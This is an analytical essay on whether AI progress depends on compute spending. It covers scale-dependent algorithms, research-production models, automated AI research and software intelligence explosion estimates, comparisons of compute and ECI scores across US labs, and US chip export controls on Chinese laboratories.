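Capabilities rose in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most algorithmic gains need larger runs. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. Reinforcement learning, which the MIT study leaves out, probably mattered too. But total spending on compute also grew, and OpenAI's computing capacity rose rapidly through 2025, so the year's gains don't show that AI can progress on a flat budget.

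Reinforcement learning may depend on scale. Forethought notes that it works only if a model sometimes succeeds at a task, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Small models also seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. If so, some of the gains in 2025 may have depended on the large pre-training runs that companies had already paid for. No one has measured how the benefit of reinforcement learning grows with compute as cleanly as Gundlach's team did for the Transformer, and Forethought considers the evidence suggestive at best.

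Forethought finds that scale dependence has two opposing implications for AI progress if compute stops growing. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than researchers had thought, which is a reason to expect slow progress in future. But each increase in compute may also open up a new group of algorithms that were useless in smaller runs. If compute stopped growing soon after a large increase, many of these algorithms would still be undiscovered, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide. Forethought also concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would restrain AI progress more than earlier estimates implied, because better algorithms would weaken the limit's effect more slowly.

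Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With A at 100 and T at 10, in arbitrary units, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. If compute stopped growing in this world, capability would soon stop rising, even if the algorithms kept improving.

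The same paper gives a reason to doubt that a real freeze would work this way. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they expected a long shortage of compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Patel and Han argue that much recent work on model design was meant to make larger runs possible, so their figure of 24 per cent a year may understate what researchers could achieve by concentrating on small ones.

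## How much compute is needed to find new algorithms

An innovation that saves compute can still be expensive to find, because researchers have to train trial models to test their ideas, including the ones that fail. If discovery depends on these experiments, part of algorithmic progress also depends on investors' money.

### The ideas-production equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

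growth rate of A = θ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training compute. R is research effort, which combines researchers' work with the compute they use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, while a smaller λ means extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, and θ sets the overall pace.

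Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year. If that continues, efficiency will be 27 times its starting level after three years. If effort stops growing, efficiency will be 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, because the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain each year. If effort instead halves once and then goes on tripling every year, efficiency will eventually triple every year again, but about seven and a half months behind schedule.

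Over the long run, efficiency grows λ ÷ β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ ÷ β is called the return to research, or r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Across the three subfields, the 90 per cent intervals range from 0.4 to 3.2. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, so their estimates do not show how much of the progress depended on compute.

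### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that a tenth of it, about $500 million, went to final training runs. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI based the split on press reports of OpenAI's total compute spending and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The amount spent outside final runs is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent testing ideas, because it includes synthetic data, which can go straight into a released model.

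Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI is therefore not the only developer that spends heavily on experiments.

One reason for this spending is that small experiments can mislead. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations help only at large scale. Ho thinks that training models on human feedback, or training them to reason, would probably have been wasted effort with a model as small as GPT-2.

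However, the experimental budget may be larger than necessary, because a laboratory with plenty of chips has little reason to use them sparingly.

### What published innovations took

Published papers suggest that many discoveries needed surprisingly little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it totals the FLOP used in all the experiments in the original paper and records the speed of the hardware.

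The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At a utilisation of 0.25 and $2 per H100-hour, they would cost about $90 today. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP, because they are faster ways to do the same calculation and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, was developed on machines about as fast as 50 H100s.

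For the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Barnett estimates that price-performance improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the experiments also became more expensive.

Barnett then considered legal caps on compute. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But if the trend continues to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.3 million at the same prices, and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. The same caps might then slow progress.

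These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training and anything companies kept secret. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few account for most of the gains. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but much of its advantage appeared only in far larger runs. Grok 4's training run used about 12 million times as much compute as the original Transformer experiments. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments or stopped the unpromising ones sooner, so some innovations may have needed even less than Barnett's figures.

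### Whether researchers can replace compute

If experimental compute runs short, researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, research effort depends on σ as follows:

R = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1 ÷ s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

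K is experimental compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. If γ is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, research effort, R, also starts at 1. If the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, R rises to about 30 when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, R rises to only 1.98, and adding more researchers could never raise it above 2. Whenever σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is available.

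Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. They used this equation:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If researchers and compute are good substitutes, a company should shift heavily towards compute as it becomes cheaper relative to wages. Companies did so, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) was 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when wages double relative to the price of compute.

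The companies may also have used more compute per person because larger frontier models require larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of their model, in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

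Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right. The one based on raw compute uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should not have changed the result. Its estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a large margin of error, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

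A worse problem with the second version is that it assumes experimental compute was always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu made this assumption because nobody outside the companies knows how much experimental compute they used each year. It fixes the number of possible frontier-scale experiments in advance, which could badly distort the result. The ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. According to Epoch AI, the report gave $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization", and it is unclear what these categories cover. The first probably includes many runs that never led to a released model, since Epoch estimates that final runs cost only $500 million.

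Barnett's results also count against the second version, which requires experiments to grow as fast as frontier training runs. The compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grew fivefold. But his data omit most large-scale tests, the experiments most likely to grow with frontier training runs.

Company budgets provide more evidence. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its spending to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If nine tenths of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 was experimental, as at OpenAI, Epoch AI's reconstructed budget implies that experimental compute was 56 per cent of the cost of finding new methods. The rest was staff and other expenses. One per cent more experimental compute would then raise research effort by about 0.56 per cent.

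Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute have both grown about threefold a year and that the return to research is 1. On those assumptions, if experimental compute stopped growing while staff numbers kept rising, algorithmic progress would eventually slow by about 56 per cent. Under the *Rosetta Stone* paper's split, freezing both training and experimental compute would cut yearly capability gains by 77 per cent, while freezing training compute alone would cut them by 48 per cent. The loss could be much larger if σ is close to zero, and smaller if researchers can easily replace experiments. The calculation also leaves out scale-dependent algorithms, which would add to the loss.

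Laboratories could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, or one that asks how much progress would slow with less compute.

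### When the researchers are AI systems

AI systems now do a growing part of this research themselves. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. A laboratory can then use compute to get labour as well as experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number of AI researchers is:

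number of AI researchers = A × inference compute ÷ compute needed to run one

Better algorithms let a company run more AI systems as researchers without any new chips, but halving its inference compute (also called run-time compute) halves the number it can run. A funding shortfall would therefore directly reduce this workforce, even if the company laid off no one.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need no more compute to run than today's models, and that OpenAI uses none of its inference compute for customers.

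OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but the growth still suggests that OpenAI now finds AI labour valuable enough to give it compute that could have gone to experiments or training.

Spending more on AI agents that do research does not always produce more research. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, the small model program that Sanderson and colleagues also used. Human contributors' work costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents made their first improvements for less, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including chips for experiments and the agents' inference. The agents' results came from a single run on one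 task, so they may not apply to research at a frontier laboratory.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per natural-log unit of efficiency > 1

They use 1 for the return to research and 6.5 for the last term, so each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive to meet the condition.

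The actual productivity gain appears to be about 9 per cent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, and ln 4 ÷ 16 is about 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2 to 4 per cent per point.

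The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. It equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the number of ECI points that better methods add each year. The table shows the threshold for some of the earlier estimates, assuming in each case that research effort triples each year.

| Basis for the estimate | ECI points a year from better methods | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
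| Slope of 15 points per tenfold increase, training compute growing fivefold a year | 3.5 | 31% |
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 7.1 | 15% |
| Slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase, training compute doubling each year | 11.2 | 10% |

The 9 per cent estimate almost reaches the lowest threshold. But if the surge in coding agents means research effort is growing more than threefold a year, all three thresholds are too low. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation leaves out the extra compute that companies could buy with the revenue from better models.

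### Whether software could accelerate on fixed hardware

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI could improve dramatically within months on a fixed stock of chips. Once AI systems can do all the research, each improvement in algorithms gives the laboratory more or better researchers, who can then find the next improvement. Progress accelerates if this research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

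Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, estimate how quickly this could happen. They average the estimates from Ho and Whitfill to get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With full automation, research effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

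The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the compute limit one of the strongest objections to the idea. Millions of AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and if σ is below 1, adding more researchers would eventually achieve almost nothing. Better algorithms would not remove the limit if experiments have to be close to frontier scale, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion.

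Training compute could be a limit too. Research effort and training compute grew together in the past, so some of the gains attributed to research in estimates of r may have appeared only because training runs got larger. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower on fixed hardware for this reason. If r fell below 1, each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last.

Researchers often avoid the dispute by building an answer into their models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out limits on training and experimental compute. At the other extreme, Whitfill and colleagues make experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress in their main forecast, which rules out acceleration on fixed hardware.

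AI researchers might find ways around a shortage of compute. Scaling laws already let people predict some results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and AI systems might extend this to more kinds of experiment. They could also improve an existing model through post-training, build better reinforcement-learning environments, or look for advances that need no experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute limits mixed and say companies would have to release more data to settle the question.

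Anson Ho's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold, implies a larger r and makes acceleration look more likely. But after studying scale-dependent algorithms, he came to think acceleration was less likely, because he expects limits on compute to be strong. He thinks automated research would certainly speed up progress, but puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year at only about 15 per cent. Even that would depend on companies' earlier spending on chips and on models capable of doing the research.

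## American companies that spent more or less than their rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI can all buy or rent the best AI chips. If spending alone determined capability, these companies would rank in the same order by compute as by their models' scores.

| Laboratory | Computing capacity at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | Best ECI score by 1 September 2026 | Months behind the frontier at release |
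|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | probably over 1 million | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 161.7 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million | 157.1 | 5 |
| xAI | 0.6 million to 0.7 million | 156.2 | 6 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | probably less than OpenAI | 155.2 | 6 |

Most of the capacity figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and they are tentative. The scores come from Epoch AI's *Models* table. The last column shows the number of months since another model first scored higher. The error margins of the bottom three scores overlap, so their order means little, but the gap between the top two laboratories and the rest is larger. In mid-September, the ten highest scores in *Models* all belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic.

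### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. Gaining those 12.4 points with GPT-4.5's methods would have required 7 to 22 times its training compute, based on the earlier estimates of 15 and 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute.

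Epoch AI attributes the gain mainly to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks. In Epoch's hypothetical example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training.

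Larger pre-training runs still appeared to improve models, despite GPT-4.5's disappointing reception. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. On the ECI, it scores 11 points more than the original GPT-4, within the range of 9 to 15 points for a tenfold increase. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, scores 5 points more than GPT-4.5.

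Commercial pressure also favoured the smaller model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an Anthropic model from October 2024. That model scores 3 points lower on the ECI, so a higher general score did not guarantee better performance at work customers wanted. A smaller model is also cheaper to run.

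The exact difference in training compute is unknown. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train and expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less. At similar prices, GPT-4.5 would have used somewhat less than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This adds to the doubts about the much higher figure that Mertens and colleagues used in their regression.

While OpenAI was developing GPT-5, its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Applying the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time or compute for. Larger models may also have produced some of GPT-5's training data, in which case part of the compute used to train them arguably belongs in GPT-5's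 total.

The saving may also have been temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months and no longer be cheap to expand. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-6 Astra that could be used to check this.

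### xAI

xAI's Grok 4 reached that point in July 2025. According to TBPN Digest (2025), xAI spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, which no other company had done. Grok 4 scored 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while the next best model scored 26.9 per cent. But it scored 146.9 on the ECI, slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro, which had come out a month earlier. GPT-5 then beat it by 3 points with about a fifth of the training compute.

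Since then, xAI has fallen further behind the frontier, from about three months at Grok 4's release to six months with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Meanwhile, its owner SpaceX put $16.4 billion of capital spending into AI in the third quarter of 2026, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that the company's computing capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts in a year.

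Much of this capacity does not help xAI improve its models. SpaceX's AI business makes most of its money by renting computing capacity to developers, including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's two main data centres, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, more than half of the two sites' combined capacity at the end of 2025. The hardware bought in the third quarter also came too late to train Grok 4.6.

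xAI was never the biggest spender, measured by its own computing capacity. At the end of 2025, it had less than half as much compute as OpenAI, although it had done the largest known training run. Its lower scores are therefore weak evidence against the importance of compute. They more strongly suggest that one very large run cannot make up for a smaller research programme, though xAI's methods may also have been worse.

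### Meta

Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2025, but its Llama 4 models disappointed. Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, scores 133.0 on the ECI, 11.6 points below the best model at the time. Meta also trained a much larger version, Behemoth, with more than three times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI notes that it did not clearly outperform other companies' best models.

Meta then formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered top researchers very large pay packages. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Meta describing the new line of models as "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts." Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scores 152.6 on the ECI, 19.5 points more than Maverick. The frontier rose by about 14 points over the same year, so Meta's gap to the frontier nearly halved, to 6 points.

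That was still not enough to put Meta in the lead. In Meta's own results, reported by Fortune (2026), Muse Spark scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 92.7 to 94.3 per cent for the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It beat them on HealthBench Hard, a test of medical questions. By August, its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, was 7 points behind the ECI frontier, which had kept rising.

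Llama 4 came out too early to benefit from most of Meta's 2025 budget. Muse Spark, which could have benefited from it, was much closer to the frontier. This is consistent with extra compute helping, but Meta replaced its researchers and methods at the same time, so it is unclear from the scores which change mattered more.

Meta owned 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, but used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Outside estimates from the middle of 2025 suggested that about half of its chips did that work and half were used for frontier AI. Meta's total capital spending is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power its AI researchers could use.

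Some companies may also accept lower scores to make their models cheaper to run. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks AI models, put the cost per task at $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.31 for Grok 4.5, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The ranking of laboratories also depends on the index. Meta was third on Artificial Analysis's index in September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but fifth among American laboratories on the ECI.

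### Anthropic

Anthropic is the best example of a company that reached the frontier with less compute than its main rival. It spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Yet Anthropic has held the highest ECI score three times, for about six weeks in early 2024 and for about twelve weeks in the summers of 2024 and 2026. Its leads were small compared with the error margins.

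In 2025, Anthropic's best models were 1 to 4 points behind the frontier when they came out. That is about the gap to expect from the difference in compute. If each doubling of training compute adds 2.8 to 4.5 points, and OpenAI had 2.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and equally good methods, OpenAI's models should have scored 3.7 to 5.9 points higher.

The difference in compute may have been smaller than the difference in spending. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 1.9 for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, and the companies may have paid different prices. If OpenAI had 1.7 times as much compute as Anthropic, the expected gap would be 2.1 to 3.4 points. Neither calculation suggests that Anthropic needed much better methods to stay as close as it did in 2025, but it would have needed some advantage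 to take the lead.

Part of OpenAI's lead also came from run-time compute. Pro versions, which reason for longer about each question, set many of its record scores. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, while the standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. That is 1 point more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released five weeks after GPT-5.5. Comparing each company's highest score can therefore exaggerate the difference in what their training runs achieved.

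Anthropic was no longer a small spender when it took the lead in June 2026. Its compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.95 billion, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to a Tom's Hardware report on Anthropic's share filing. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Even if OpenAI spent only a third of that in the first half, Anthropic spent about half as much. Anthropic may have devoted a larger share of its compute to training, but neither company has published how much compute it used to train its 2026 models.

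### Looking for a cheap frontier model

No company in Epoch's table has reached the frontier on a small budget. The table lists 23 models that set a record among either reasoning or non-reasoning models between March 2023 and June 2026. All 23 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the five developers that Epoch considers richest in compute.

Smaller companies have remained well behind. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released Inkling-Small in July 2026 with an ECI score of 150.2, about 12 points below the best model and nine months behind the frontier. Mistral, a French company, was 19 points and 16 months behind with Mistral Medium 3.5 in April. Some Chinese developers came closer, despite restrictions on the chips they could buy. Highly specialised models get low scores on the ECI, so a small company could lead in a narrow field without ranking near the top.

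Anthropic looks much cheaper if we count only the investors' money it has used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion. By 2026, customers' payments covered most of its costs. But Anthropic needed outside capital before it had that revenue, and it has now committed to spend about $800 billion on compute. A laboratory can therefore need a lot of compute without always needing new investment to pay for it.

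### Necessary and sufficient spending

Meta's experience with Llama 4 suggests that heavy spending is not enough to reach the frontier. So does Google's position in the table, since Google owns more AI compute than any other company. No company has built a frontier model cheaply, which suggests that heavy spending is necessary but does not prove it.

Some of the link between compute and capability exists because good models attract money, which pays for more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company then rented Colossus 1. Researchers with a promising cheap method may also raise money before releasing a frontier model, so they would appear in the data as big spenders even if they could have managed with less.

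Comparisons between companies also miss the benefits that one company's spending brings to others. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own. If these companies learned from OpenAI's work, they benefited from experiments they did not pay for, which made their spending look more productive.

Comparisons between laboratories may understate the effect of a funding shortfall across the whole industry. A laboratory that halves its budget alone can still copy methods that its rivals discover. If every laboratory halved its budget, their ranking might stay the same, but they would all have fewer new methods to copy. Progress at the frontier could then slow considerably, even though differences in spending between laboratories had explained little of the difference in their scores.

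## Chinese laboratories under chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. The restrictions work as a natural experiment because they limit access to chips for Chinese laboratories but not for American ones. If capability depends heavily on compute, Chinese models should trail American ones by about as much as the shortage of chips implies.

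The export controls are a messy experiment because the US government changed its rules almost every year, smugglers and foreign data centres supplied some of the missing chips, and Chinese laboratories were short of money as well as hardware.

### Four years of changing rules

The first export rule, in October 2022, covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making them. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, calls it one of two shocks to Chinese developers that autumn, along with the release of ChatGPT a month later. The rule applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 with slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it legally for part of 2023.

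A second rule, in October 2023, banned the H800 as well. It also barred sales to other countries of chips meant for companies headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not specify whether those companies could rent chips in foreign data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), renting appeared to be legal, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

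Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed but faster memory, so it suits running models better than training them. The Trump administration stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

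The H200 is a much stronger chip, with the H100's peak speed and more memory. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing, a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers.

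On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible even though more companies had licences.

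By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company's American allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but the company had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Financial Express reports that by November, several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Meanwhile, Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

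A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts rented compute too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is around 750 H100s. BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review expects to surprise many companies in the region.

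Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

### The size of the compute gap

About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips made in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. That puts China's total stock at about 2 million H100 equivalents, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million at the time. The H200s held in Hong Kong would have raised China's stock by about 30 per cent.

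Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make enough AI chips to replace those restricted by export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, which US rules also restrict, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

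The controls account for only part of the gap, because Chinese companies also spend much less. Semafor (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that leading Chinese companies would invest more than $70 billion in infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $490 billion in the United States. American plans then grew, and Brookings (2026) put those of the four largest companies at $650 billion. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That 23-fold difference overstates the gap in compute, because companies such as Alibaba pay for data centres from their own profits.

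Two Chinese laboratories, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, published their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared these figures with their estimate for OpenAI:

| Laboratory | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
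| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai's figure covers only compute it bought from other companies, so its real spending was somewhat higher. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more money but publish no comparable figures. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) therefore uses a round tenfold disadvantage for Chinese laboratories.

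The gap in training compute is similar or larger. These estimates and scores come from a table by Epoch AI, which recalculates the index from time to time, so some scores differ by a point or two from those in earlier sections:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
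| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
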